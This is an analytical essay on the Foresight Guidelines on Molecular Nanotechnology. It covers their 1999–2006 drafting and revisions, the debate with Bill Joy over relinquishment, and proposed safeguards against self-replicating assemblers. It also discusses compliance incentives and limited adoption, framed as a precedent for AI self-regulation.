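# The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology as a Precedent for AI Self-Regulation

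## What the Guidelines were and how they came to be written

The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology ("the Guidelines") are voluntary rules written for a technology that did not exist at the time. Twelve people began drafting them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published the first public version in June 2000. The central rule concerns machines that can copy themselves: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The Guidelines also include some general principles and a list of design rules.

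People compare the Guidelines with the safety policies of AI companies because AI developers have also written safety rules for themselves, and many of those rules concern dangers they expect from systems more capable than any they have built so far.

### Assemblers, replicators and gray goo

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build products of any size while controlling where each molecule goes. Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology consists instead of materials with useful properties at sizes below 100 nanometres. Neil Jacobstein, who led the revision of the Guidelines, put those materials in a separate class in his *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), since the main worry about them is toxicity.

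The key device in molecular nanotechnology is the assembler, a proposed machine about the size of a bacterium. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who attended the Monterey workshop, compares it to a computer-driven loom. He likens biotechnology to making clothes by training spiders and silkworms, because it depends on what living things can already do. An assembler's tiny arms would repeatedly grab atoms and bond them together, following a program. Living cells similarly follow instructions in DNA to build proteins, and proponents took this as proof that molecular machinery can work. They wanted to build machines that could also handle materials cells cannot, such as diamond.

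A single assembler would be too slow to manufacture goods in bulk. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, imagined a machine that could place a million atoms a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one such machine would need more than a trillion years to produce it. The proposed solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers. A machine that can copy itself is called a replicator. In a talk at Stanford in January 2000, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein said that self-replication would cut costs dramatically and allow manufacture on an industrial scale.

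Copying was also the source of the danger, because each copy could make more copies. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's illustration of a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and building one copy every thousand seconds. The original working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also replicated, the population would double with each round of copying and pass 68 billion in the same time.

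The same arithmetic applies to mass. If a replicator has a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, roughly that of a small bacterium, then after *n* doublings the total mass is 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, fifty doublings turn one machine into about a kilogram of machines. At a thousand seconds per doubling, that takes just under fourteen hours. Ten more doublings take less than three hours and bring the total to over a tonne.

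A replicator in a bottle of chemicals stops multiplying when the chemicals run out. The fear was that a replicator could escape and use the natural environment as raw material, a scenario known as gray goo. Such a machine would have to be autonomous, carrying both the equipment and the instructions to copy itself. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

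The doubling calculation ignores physical limits on growth. Robert Freitas, who later reviewed the Guidelines, examined these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Replicators would need energy and particular chemical elements, they could spread only so fast, and they would give off heat. Reynolds concluded from this analysis that gray goo was virtually impossible to create by accident and hard to create on purpose. Freitas then worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, so he was not neutral, but the physical limits he listed do not depend on his employer.

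Nobody could build an assembler in 1999. Jacobstein told his Stanford audience that the ability to place molecules at will in three dimensions was "not here today", and reported that researchers usually expected it between 2010 and 2020. In 2006 he still described the technology as a research matter that might take more than a decade to mature. By 2025 nobody had publicly demonstrated a working assembler.

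### The Monterey workshop

Concern about self-copying machines is much older than the workshop. Freitas and Merkle trace it through decades of fiction and cite a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson called such machines, used unwisely, "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler began to think about molecular manufacturing in the late 1970s. According to Reynolds, he at first kept quiet about it for fear of where it might lead, then realised that others could have the idea too. The physicist Richard Feynman had already sketched it in 1959. Drexler concluded that the technology was coming anyway and that the responsible course was to steer it.

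Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* described the promise of molecular nanotechnology and some possible safeguards, and he founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for the technology he expected. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a sister foundation established in 1991, funded technical work towards building it. Foresight members discussed regulation throughout the 1990s, and the two organisations then jointly sponsored the Monterey workshop of 19 to 21 February 1999.

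The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* name twelve participants: James Bennett, Greg Burch, Drexler, Jacobstein, Tanya Jones, Ralph Merkle, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker, Christine Peterson, Reynolds and Philippe Van Nedervelde. The list gives no affiliations, but other documents supply roles for five of them. Drexler and Merkle were technologists, Reynolds was a lawyer, and Peterson was Foresight's president and so a professional advocate. Jacobstein chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, and Merkle was on Foresight's board of advisors by the time the Guidelines came out. At least four of the twelve had close ties to the sponsors.

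Reynolds later wrote that the participants came from "the scientific, defense, environmental, and legal communities", but did not say who came from which. It is unclear whether any regulator attended. Established laboratories had some representation, since Merkle was at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center when he appeared before Congress four months later. Bill Joy, who became the technology's best-known critic the following year, is not on the list. The participants whose positions are known all wanted the technology to go ahead, though the drafters mention a diversity of views at the workshop.

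### From draft to publication

The group left Monterey with a common draft, which they planned to review among themselves, discuss at Foresight meetings during 1999 and then put on the web. They hoped that organisations sponsoring research in the field would endorse and adopt it. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the programme for a meeting in May 2000, contains the fullest account of what followed. Jacobstein led discussions of the draft in May and November 1999, and the participants revised it several times.

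The draft Guidelines reached Congress on 22 June 1999, attached to Merkle's testimony before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science. The hearing was mainly about funding, so legislators received the safety rules along with the case for paying for the research. An interagency workshop had called for a federal programme of nanotechnology research, according to the Foresight Institute's *Historical Interest* notice on the transcript. The American Institute of Physics reported that the witnesses agreed on the need for federal funding and that Merkle compared the scale of the task to developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets.

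The participants were still debating in April 2000 whether the text was ready for a wide readership when *Wired* published Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and his warning about self-replicating technologies drew far more attention than Foresight's meetings had. Freitas then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it again. The Guidelines came out two months after the article. The timing suggests that Joy hurried the drafters along, although they wrote only that he raised public awareness.

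Foresight invited Joy to discuss version 3.6 at a workshop session that Jacobstein led in May 2000. Joy made constructive suggestions, including one about insurance for developers, and Jacobstein worked the feedback into version 3.7. The programme for Foresight's gathering of 19–21 May also included a session on "run-away AI". Its outline asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 30 years, and said it was hard to see how anyone could contain or control such a system.

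Version 3.7 appeared on 14 June 2000. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), described full development of nanotechnology as "decades away" and presented this as time to discuss what further rules and enforcement it would need. Jacobstein called the text the beginning of a policy dialogue. Readers could comment on it line by line using web software called Crit. The Guidelines were purely voluntary, but the drafters wrote that later versions should become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework.

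### Relinquishment or self-imposed controls

Joy and the drafters both thought molecular nanotechnology was feasible and took its dangers seriously, but they disagreed about whether anyone should develop it.

Joy saw self-replication as the common danger in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". The nuclear weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and its chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually needed large facilities. Joy thought the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals. Companies were developing them for profit, under competitive pressure, and he saw no plan and "no brakes".

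Joy had little faith in technical protection. On rereading *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years, he found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. That left what he called relinquishment, giving up development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

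His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. He admitted that this was an easier case than his own. Nanotechnology would have large commercial uses that nobody could separate cleanly from the military ones, so checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of ethics and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

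The drafters replied that a ban would fail and that its failure would make matters worse. In the Foresight Institute text, they reasoned that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. Reynolds argued that a ban on assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research leading up to them, while a broad ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because the main tools of nanotechnology research were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves, whereas nuclear programmes need enrichment plants.

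The drafters also thought a ban would sacrifice the technology's benefits. They expected cheap, clean manufacturing, new medicine, and greater abundance that would ease conflicts over resources. Freitas and Merkle argued that a ban would also delay defences, because it would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop countermeasures to hostile replicators. The drafters wanted researchers to adopt controls early, before an alarmed government imposed badly informed ones. Their model was the NIH Guidelines, the rules for research on recombinant DNA that the US National Institutes of Health first issued in 1976. The drafters left open whether voluntary controls would be enough, and as a group they endorsed no treaty.

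The argument about the 0.01% is a strong objection to a ban, but it applies to the Guidelines too, because anyone prepared to defy a ban would hardly obey a voluntary code. If one group of evaders could cause a catastrophe, self-regulation does not help unless the people who follow the rules can defend everyone against those who do not. The drafters believed such a defence was possible, given time and research. Joy thought it would be about as dangerous as the attack. Nobody could test either view in 2000, because neither the replicators nor the defences existed.

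The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1998 conversation with Joy had set off Joy's worries, proposed a middle position in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He opposed abandoning whole fields because he thought this would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, and his leading example was Foresight's rule against machines that can replicate in a natural environment. On this reading, the Guidelines already contained a narrow relinquishment, which gave up a single class of machine and allowed the rest of the research to continue. Kurzweil thought that any disagreement between him and Joy was about how broad a relinquishment was feasible and desirable.

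## The technical rules against uncontrolled replication

Version 3.7, as the Foresight Institute published it, has three lists. Eight general principles deal mostly with policy, such as access to the technology, liability for misuse and the form regulation should take. Seven development principles cover the conduct of research and manufacturing, and six design guidelines cover what engineers should build into their devices.

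The Foresight Guidelines use "must not" only once in their development principles and design guidelines, for the central ban on replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system is "discouraged" rather than banned, and so is mutation outside sealed laboratories. Nearly all the other rules in these sections use "should", sometimes softened with "whenever possible".

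The ban covers any design that could survive in the wild, even if it never leaves the laboratory. It allows a replicator that works only in a tank of special chemicals.

The weaker wording on evolution leaves a gap. A replicator that cannot survive outside today might have descendants that can, if copying errors build up and a few of them help. The ban therefore holds over many generations only if the machines cannot evolve. Freitas and Merkle's definition of an "inherently safe" replicator requires that it cannot survive mutation or evolve and that it does not compete with living things for resources. Jacobstein closed the gap in his 2004 rewrite of the Guidelines, version 4, published by the Foresight Institute, under which any self-replicating machines are to be "incapable of evolutionary change".

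### Fuel, instructions and time limits

The drafters listed several ways to keep a replicator dependent on its makers. One was to design it to run only on a single artificial fuel, or to require artificial "vitamins" that do not exist in any natural environment. An escaped machine could then copy itself only until its supply ran out.

Freitas and Merkle's own assembler design required vitamins for replication. The machine could make products containing only carbon and hydrogen without them, but to build a daughter machine it would have to import 30 atoms each of silicon and tin, or of similar elements, for the tips of its tools. An operator could withhold these atoms to prevent the machine from reproducing while still letting it manufacture goods.

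This safeguard fails if the vitamin is available in the outside environment. Silicon is abundant in sand and rock, so a design that used silicon as the vitamin would be safe only if the machine could not use it in those forms. The safeguard would also fail if a mutation let the machine use a substitute, or if someone deliberately supplied the vitamin.

Broadcast architecture withholds information instead of materials. In Drexler's original assembler proposal, as in living things, each replicator carried a complete set of plans. Freitas and Merkle describe an alternative in which one central computer keeps the plans and transmits instructions to many simple constructors. Each constructor receives its instructions only as it carries them out. Drexler suggested sending the signals as changes in pressure. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends out instructions as RNA, which up to ten million ribosomes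 follow to make proteins.

A constructor that drifted out of range of the central computer would stop, because it could not work alone. Freitas and Merkle thought this was clearest when the computer was large and under direct human control. If somebody shrank the computer and sent it with the constructors, the combination would be an autonomous replicator.

Broadcasting also creates a weakness, because the constructors would obey anyone who could send the right signals. Freitas and Merkle considered it an advantage that an operator could quickly redirect the machines to build something new, but a hijacker could do the same. Viruses hijack cells this way, by getting ribosomes to follow viral instructions. Dyson told Freitas and Merkle that encryption against hijacking was the idea in the Guidelines that interested him most, and he wondered whether cells had evolved anything like it. Jacobstein's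 2006 draft specified that the broadcast instructions should be encrypted.

Another proposal was to route control signals throughout a device so that its subassemblies would not work on their own. This would help if a machine broke apart, or if someone removed its fabrication equipment and tried to use it elsewhere. It would not stop an intact machine from replicating, and a capable engineer might supply the missing signals to a stolen part.

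Termination dates would make devices stop working after a set time, which limits how long an escape can last but not necessarily how large it becomes. At the rate in Drexler's illustration, a bacterium-sized replicator set to stop after a day could double 86 times and produce about 77 million tonnes of machines, if nothing else limited growth. The date would therefore have to fall within hours, or work alongside something that slowed replication. Copies would also have to inherit the original's date instead of starting a fresh count, a detail the Guidelines leave out. A broken clock or a copying error in the date could remove the limit.

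If replication systems kept audit trails, investigators could work out how many copies existed and where they came from. Developers might also take more care if they knew that others could trace their machines. But audit trails do not physically prevent uncontrolled replication, and they would be useless if a fault corrupted them or somebody falsified them. The Foresight Guidelines also call for developers to guard their designs and encrypt device instructions, to discourage piracy and irresponsible spread.

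### Encrypted blueprints

For any replicators that still carried their own blueprints, the Foresight Guidelines called for encryption "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". The purpose was to keep the replicators from evolving, whereas most encryption is meant to keep secrets.

Freitas and Merkle take three requirements for evolution by natural selection from earlier work in biology: things must multiply, they must pass on their characteristics, and the inheritance must sometimes be inexact. A replicator meets the first two by definition, so a safety engineer has to target the third. Copying errors will happen, but if every error turns the decoded blueprint into noise, no mutant will work well enough to replicate.

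Whether this succeeds depends on the cipher, which the drafters did not name. As an illustration, suppose that eight bits of a blueprint, 01101001, set the length of a robot arm at 105 units. Counter mode, a common way of encrypting data, uses a key to generate a stream of random-looking bits. Each 1 in the stream flips the corresponding bit of the blueprint, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Step | Bits | Arm length |
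|---|---|---|
| Original blueprint | 01101001 | 105 |
| Stream from the cipher | 11000101 | |
| Encrypted blueprint | 10101100 | |
| Encrypted blueprint after a one-bit copying error | 10101101 | |
| Blueprint decoded by the daughter machine | 01101000 | 104 |

If a daughter machine builds an arm one unit too short, the machine may still work well, and its own daughters will inherit the change. The encryption hides the blueprint from outsiders but does not make the machines any less able to evolve.

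Other modes garble more of the data. The widely used AES cipher works on blocks of 128 bits. According to the US standards agency NIST, an error in a block encrypted in electronic codebook or cipher block chaining mode gives each bit of the decoded block about a 50% chance of being wrong. On average, one wrong bit in the copy would change 64 bits of the blueprint. In counter mode and the related output feedback mode, only the matching bit changes.

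Garbling a block still falls short of what the drafters wanted. A blueprint of a million bits would fill about 7,800 blocks, and in electronic codebook mode an error in one block leaves all the others intact. If the damaged block described a part the machine could do without, the mutant might survive. To meet the drafters' aim, the cipher would have to treat the entire blueprint as one block, so that any error scrambles all of it. NIST's *Accordion Requirements* (2025) sets out requirements for such ciphers, which can process messages of various sizes.

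A developer could easily assume, wrongly, that damaged encrypted data is unrecoverable. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023) mentions numerous online posts that make this mistake. It warns against relying on the standard modes to detect changes to data and recommends a separate cryptographic check.

Freitas and Merkle discuss a simpler check for replicators that uses a checksum, a number calculated from the blueprint. If the number came out wrong, the machine would stop building, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. This could catch most accidental errors whatever the cipher, but only if the checking mechanism stayed intact. An ordinary checksum also offers little protection against someone who alters the blueprint on purpose.

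A self-replicating machine could pass on a defect even if every copy of its blueprint were perfect, so encryption and checksums would not catch it. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out to Freitas and Merkle that a badly built robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. He suggested auditing designs to check that probable small changes could not lead to another working machine. He thought human designs had an advantage because they tend to contain precise patterns that break easily, whereas living things have evolved to tolerate small changes.

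### How much protection do layers add?

The drafters did not expect any single safeguard to be enough. Version 3.7 calls for more research on the safeguards, and Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* lists their technical strengths and weaknesses among the questions for a conference talk.

Freitas and Merkle later catalogued 137 properties in which replicators can differ, including the share of its own parts that a machine can make and whether its offspring can reproduce. Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, describes these properties as falling into 12 dimensions and four broad categories. Jacobstein's 2006 draft treats each property as a potential control point, where engineers might add a safety feature or a way to deactivate the machine. For instance, making the offspring sterile would prevent exponential growth because only the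 original could make copies.

Freitas and Merkle argued that dozens of redundant safeguards could make malfunctions as unlikely as a designer wished. If a machine has five safeguards that fail independently, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is one in 10¹⁵. But starting from one machine, fifty doublings produce about 10¹⁵ machines, so on average about one of them would have no working safeguard.

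The failures might also be connected, because a single fault in a machine's control system could disable both its termination date and its checksum. The figure of 137 is therefore a poor guide to how safe a replicator would be, since it only counts design choices.

### Manufacturing without replicators

"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Drexler and Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating assemblers, contrary to earlier assumptions, and that using them would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. Manufacturers could instead make nanoscale tools and put them together in factories. The factories would join small parts into larger ones in a series of steps, as Merkle had described in 1997. The machines would do jobs like those of conveyor belts and assembly robots, and would be inert if removed from the factory.

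Output could still grow quickly without a small machine that contains everything needed to copy itself, because people can use tools to make more and better tools. The Foresight Institute explained in 2004 that Drexler's early focus on self-replication came from the biological model in his 1981 paper, and that the logic of the technology had since led to a non-biological approach.

Jacobstein built this argument into version 4, released in October 2004. Designs for molecular manufacturing should now avoid self-replicating machines entirely, and developers should not use such machines except in "approved and controlled circumstances". The older safeguards still applied to any replicators that people built anyway. Those machines should depend absolutely on something, such as a material or information, that was available only where someone deliberately provided it. Jacobstein also turned the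 rules into scorecards that organisations could use to rate themselves.

Version 4 defines a replicator as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build others like itself. Read strictly, this definition excludes a machine that receives its instructions by broadcast, yet the same document lists externally supplied information as a safeguard for replicators. Jacobstein resolved this inconsistency in 2006 by distinguishing autonomous from non-autonomous replicators.

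The change removed much of the original rationale for the technical rules, which rested on the assumption that cheap manufacturing required replicators. If factories can do the same work, a company gives up little by avoiding replicators and can obey the central prohibition much more easily. Accidents also become less likely, because ordinary manufacturing would not involve machines that could replicate out of control. Phoenix said that runaway replication could result only from deliberate and difficult engineering.

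Jacobstein kept the rules on replicators because such machines were still theoretically possible and had dominated public concern. By 2006, he thought the main risk from manufacturing was what people chose to make, including large quantities of cheap weapons. The argument for this change came largely from inside the group, and Drexler also reviewed version 4. Nobody could test whether Drexler and Phoenix were right, because no working molecular factory existed.

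### Deliberate misuse

All these safeguards depend on the designer choosing to include them. Someone trying to build a dangerous replicator could leave out the vitamin dependence, the termination date and the encryption. The move to factories does not help either, because a person who wants a weapon does not care whether replicators make goods efficiently.

The drafters accepted much of this objection. They wrote in version 3.7 that the Guidelines should cover most risks of normal development and use, but could only mitigate deliberate abuse "as much as possible". They compared this to the way people still misuse cars despite safer designs, traffic laws and compulsory insurance. The comparison is weak for replicators because cars cannot copy themselves. Jacobstein wrote more bluntly in 2006 that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get round most guidelines and built-in controls.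 He thought terrorists might be able to engineer an autonomous replicator, though with considerable difficulty.

The Foresight Guidelines came to recommend defences against machines built by other people. In version 4, Jacobstein compared rogue replicators to computer viruses and recommended a mix of education, safer designs, law, and research on monitoring and defensive systems. He also wanted regulators to sponsor work on an "immune system" of nanodevices, and by 2006 he was suggesting that it should be in place before an attack.

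Freitas and Merkle were more confident. They wanted national and international law to prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe. If someone built one anyway, they expected mechanical versions of existing defences against harmful organisms to work at least as well as the originals. But immune systems evolved over millions of years of exposure to disease, and the designer of a new replicator could look for weaknesses that no natural germ has exploited.

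Jacobstein conceded that an attacker might reprogram an immune system to turn on itself, a danger close to the one Joy had raised against Drexler's active shield. He proposed redundant security and constant improvement, which he admitted might become a "predator-prey" cycle between attackers and defenders. He also thought the defenders might need replicators of their own to watch the environment and respond quickly. These would be non-autonomous and have built-in safeguards, but they would have to work in the open environment, where the central rule was meant to stop replicators from multiplying.

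## How compliance was to be encouraged, and how far the Guidelines were adopted

Technical safeguards work only if developers include them, so the Guidelines also had to give people reasons to comply. Version 3.7 proposed several rewards and penalties but seldom said which organisation would administer them.

### Rewards and penalties

Joy had suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The published Guidelines said only that insurance discounts "could" go to organisations that certified their compliance. A discount matters little to a company that does not have to buy a policy. The Guidelines also named no independent certifier, so a company could presumably vouch for itself. Some insurers were interested in the field. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, cites a 2004 report on nanotechnology's risks by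 the reinsurer Swiss Re. But nobody was building replicators, and without any record of accidents, insurers could not have worked out how much safer a compliant developer was.

The Guidelines also proposed restricting the means of developing molecular manufacturing, "whenever possible", to responsible actors who had agreed to use them. Products that satisfied the rules would be open to everyone. Suppliers of advanced tools would have had to enforce the restriction by turning customers away, and in 2000 there were no such suppliers. The first developer to succeed could have controlled others' access to the tools, but nobody could have withheld them from that developer. Reynolds compared this kind of licensing to controls on explosives, which criminals get round through theft, bribery or home-made mixtures of fertiliser and fuel oil.

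Under the Guidelines, those who refused to follow responsible principles were to face a competitive disadvantage in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. Patent holders, trading partners and governments could have imposed this, but only by acting together, since a company shut out by one supplier could go to another. The penalty would also work only if those who complied owned what the others needed, so companies that refused could ignore it if they were ahead.

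Legal liability needed no new institution, because courts already handled accidents and crimes. But investigators would have had to trace a replicator to its maker, which is one use for the audit trails in the technical rules. Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. An accident that ruined a town would already bankrupt a small firm, so the firm would face no larger financial penalty for ruining a continent.

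For later versions, the drafters imagined laboratory certification, random inspections and "stiff legal and economic penalties". They admitted that enforcement would be imperfect, but thought that unpredictable inspections and swift punishment would deter violations. They did not identify a regulator with the legal powers over molecular nanotechnology that this would have required. In 2006 Jacobstein suggested that existing US agencies would eventually share the work, with the NIH responsible for health and safety, the Environmental Protection Agency for pollution, and defence and intelligence agencies for weapons.

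Jim Von Ehr, the chief executive of Zyvex, said in the Foresight Institute's June 2000 announcement that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge to follow the Guidelines before funding advanced work. This idea was more practical because the agencies already existed and had money to withhold. By 2005 the federal nanotechnology programme oversaw about $1.2 billion in funding, according to a speaker at a National Research Council workshop.

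### The case against a ban or a treaty

Version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines argued that a 99.99% effective ban "would" result in development by the 0.01% who evaded it. Version 4 says only that it "could", which is easier to defend, since a small underground group might lack the people or money to succeed.

Reynolds thought that even if a ban stopped 99.999% of research, the remaining projects, sponsored by rogue states, would do about as much harm as unrestricted research. But he accepted that a moratorium on specific lines of work might be appropriate one day, as it had been in early biotechnology.

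How useful a leaky ban is depends on the danger, but against accidents it could do a great deal of good. If 10,000 projects each had a one in 10,000 chance of accidentally releasing a dangerous replicator, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99.99% effective ban would leave one project and a risk of 0.01%. Even if that project were a hundred times as careless as the average, the risk would be only 1%.

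Deliberate attacks are different because one capable group may be enough, and that group is the least likely to obey a ban. A ban might also stop the research that others need for defence. The drafters' argument against a ban is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse, but their own rules were mainly designed to prevent accidents. Their other reasons for opposing a ban, including the loss of the technology's benefits, do not depend on the 0.01%.

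The drafters were more cautious about treaties. They worried that a treaty would harm only "the U.S. and other rule following nations" economically and militarily, and that countries would ignore rules they found too strict. But they saw "reasonable arguments on both sides" and, as a group, endorsed no treaty.

By 2004 Reynolds's law students had analysed the existing arms-control treaties, and the drafters concluded from this work that the treaties would probably not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Version 4 of the Guidelines, published by the Foresight Institute, accepts that treaties might cover particular weapons but opposes adding the whole technology to them, on the grounds that molecular nanotechnology is a way of making things and so has more in common with chemistry than with chemical weapons.

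Jacobstein added two historical examples in version 6. Joy had cited the ban on biological weapons as a model, but Jacobstein objected that countries had violated that treaty on a massive scale from the start. He thought nuclear agreements had worked better, partly because the raw materials were scarce. Molecular manufacturing would use carbon, which is abundant. He also thought sensors built with nanotechnology might make future treaties easier to verify.

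Martine Rothblatt, who had commented on the drafts, proposed a different kind of treaty, which would give an international organisation exclusive worldwide rights to produce replicators (Lewis, 2009, *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*). Evasion would be as much of a problem as under a ban, but the organisation could keep developing defences.

### Scorecards and later revisions

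Version 4 includes three scorecards for users to rate their own compliance with each item from 0 (none) to 5 (high).

| Scorecard | Items | Best score | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 8 | 40 | Develop products using an analysis of their whole life cycle |
| Industry | 8 | 40 | Design devices to limit proliferation and leave audit trails |
| Governments | 11 | 55 | Restrict replicator development to responsible actors who accept the Guidelines |

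Jacobstein chose this format because self-assessment was becoming standard in quality-control programmes. He wrote that precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage and that more exact instructions would probably follow. He also moved the insurance discounts, access restrictions and commercial penalties to the government scorecard, which made it clearer who should arrange them. His one significant addition was that organisations wanting to use advanced forms of the technology would have to accept third-party inspection, with protection for trade secrets.

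A self-score can help a company notice a rule it has overlooked. It may also show whether practice is improving, if the same people score the company in the same way each year. However, outsiders cannot tell from a self-score whether the company is telling the truth, and they cannot use it to compare companies because the scorecards do not define what separates a 2 from a 4.

The totals would also have been misleading. Four of the eight industry items concern avoiding replicators or making any replicators safe, so a sunscreen manufacturer with no plans to build replicators could claim 20 of the 40 points without changing anything. The absolute ban on replication in the wild had become part of a single item worth 5 points, and a company could lose those points and still report a respectable total. No organisation is known to have published its scores.

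Jacobstein discussed revised versions at a National Academy of Sciences workshop in February 2005 and at an Aspen Institute seminar that July. He presented version 5 in October, after comments from Joy, Kurzweil, Drexler and others. The Foresight Institute released version 6 on the morning of 6 April 2006, when David Forrest, one of its research associates, spoke at a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology.

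Version 6 says more about government. In 2000 the drafters had called the need for controls beyond voluntary ones "an open question". Jacobstein now assumed that some such controls would come, and expected the public to want oversight by elected representatives. Yet he also became more confident in informal pressure. Version 4 says that professional norms may "in some instances" be as effective as law in preventing unsafe practices, while version 6 calls them "at least as effective", without citing new evidence. Three years later, Lewis still described the April 2006 draft as the current version.

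### Who adopted the Guidelines?

The drafters' stated goal was adoption by research sponsors. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing was one, but it had helped to produce the Guidelines.

Zyvex is the only company on record as endorsing the Guidelines. Von Ehr said in the June 2000 announcement that it "fully supports" them, and Freitas and Merkle describe Zyvex as the first corporate supporter. Freitas and Merkle had both worked on the Guidelines and were employed by Zyvex, so the endorsement was hardly independent. It also required little of the company, which had no replicators to make safe. Von Ehr mentioned no change to how Zyvex worked.

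No second corporate supporter is known, and no funder, government agency or insurer is known to have adopted the Guidelines. A laboratory could have followed them quietly, but Foresight had every reason to publicise an adopter and named none in its account of the revisions up to 2006.

The Guidelines had some influence in Congress. Peterson and Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee in April 2003, and a House hearing paper mentioned the Guidelines when introducing Peterson. According to Freitas and Merkle, the two later advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill, and the Guidelines helped shape the wording of one amendment. That amendment called for a study of whether safety standards were needed, covering replicators, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies.

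The final law, as reproduced by the National Academies, ordered two studies. One was on molecular self-assembly, and Freitas and Merkle complained that the law asked for nothing more. The other was on the need for standards or guidelines for responsible development, and its subjects included self-replicating machines. In this law, Congress therefore asked whether rules for replicators were needed but did not adopt any.

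The National Research Council carried out the review and published it in 2006. Its chapter on responsible development is mostly about the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, and the chapter's only recommendation is to expand research on those effects. The main text cites the voluntary rules that biologists drew up for recombinant DNA, but not the Foresight Guidelines.

Nobody presented the Guidelines at the Council's workshop on responsible development in March 2005 either. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said there that most companies did not see where standards fitted into their bottom line, but a speaker from Intel said that it asked its university suppliers and the nanotechnology start-ups it was investing in to follow its environmental, health and safety standards. Foresight's drafters had wanted much the same commercial pressure, but Intel was using it for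 its own rules on workplace and environmental hazards.

Foresight also tried to work through established standards bodies. In July 2005 it joined the US group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. The work described in *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* was mainly on terminology. After three years the international committee had still not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

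Reynolds gave the Guidelines their most favourable legal assessment. He called them "a promising regulatory approach" and thought they could protect the field from hasty legislation. His example of such legislation was the Communications Decency Act, a US law on internet content. It followed a *Time* cover story about online pornography that relied on a study critics later discredited. He thought the Guidelines would give Congress some careful thinking to draw on if it became similarly alarmed about nanotechnology. Reynolds had attended the Monterey workshop and later edited version 4, so he was assessing a project of his own. He conceded that the Guidelines were more like advice for people writing regulations than regulations themselves.

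After restating the goal of endorsement and adoption in version 6, Jacobstein wrote that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation of industry "made acceptance difficult". But he believed the Guidelines had achieved another of their goals, to start a useful dialogue among researchers, policymakers and the public.

Lewis, who helped to publish version 6 of the Guidelines on Foresight's website, suggested a simpler reason for the lack of uptake: none of the work needed over the next decade or so depended on rules for stopping replicators from escaping. A laboratory could have adopted the Guidelines in full without changing its work.

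### The NIH Guidelines as a model

The drafters' main evidence that voluntary rules could work was the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, which Jacobstein discussed in 2006 under the heading "Successful Precedent". Privately funded researchers had kept submitting their experiments for review though they were not required to. The drafters also said the rules had worked as intended, although the NIH had gradually relaxed them.

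Scientists took the first steps themselves. In the early 1970s Paul Berg was working with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and some colleagues feared that his research might create an infectious form of cancer. Berg agreed to postpone his experiment. In 1974 he and other scientists publicly called for a moratorium on the most worrying work. Reynolds reports that researchers generally observed it until they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to develop detailed guidelines.

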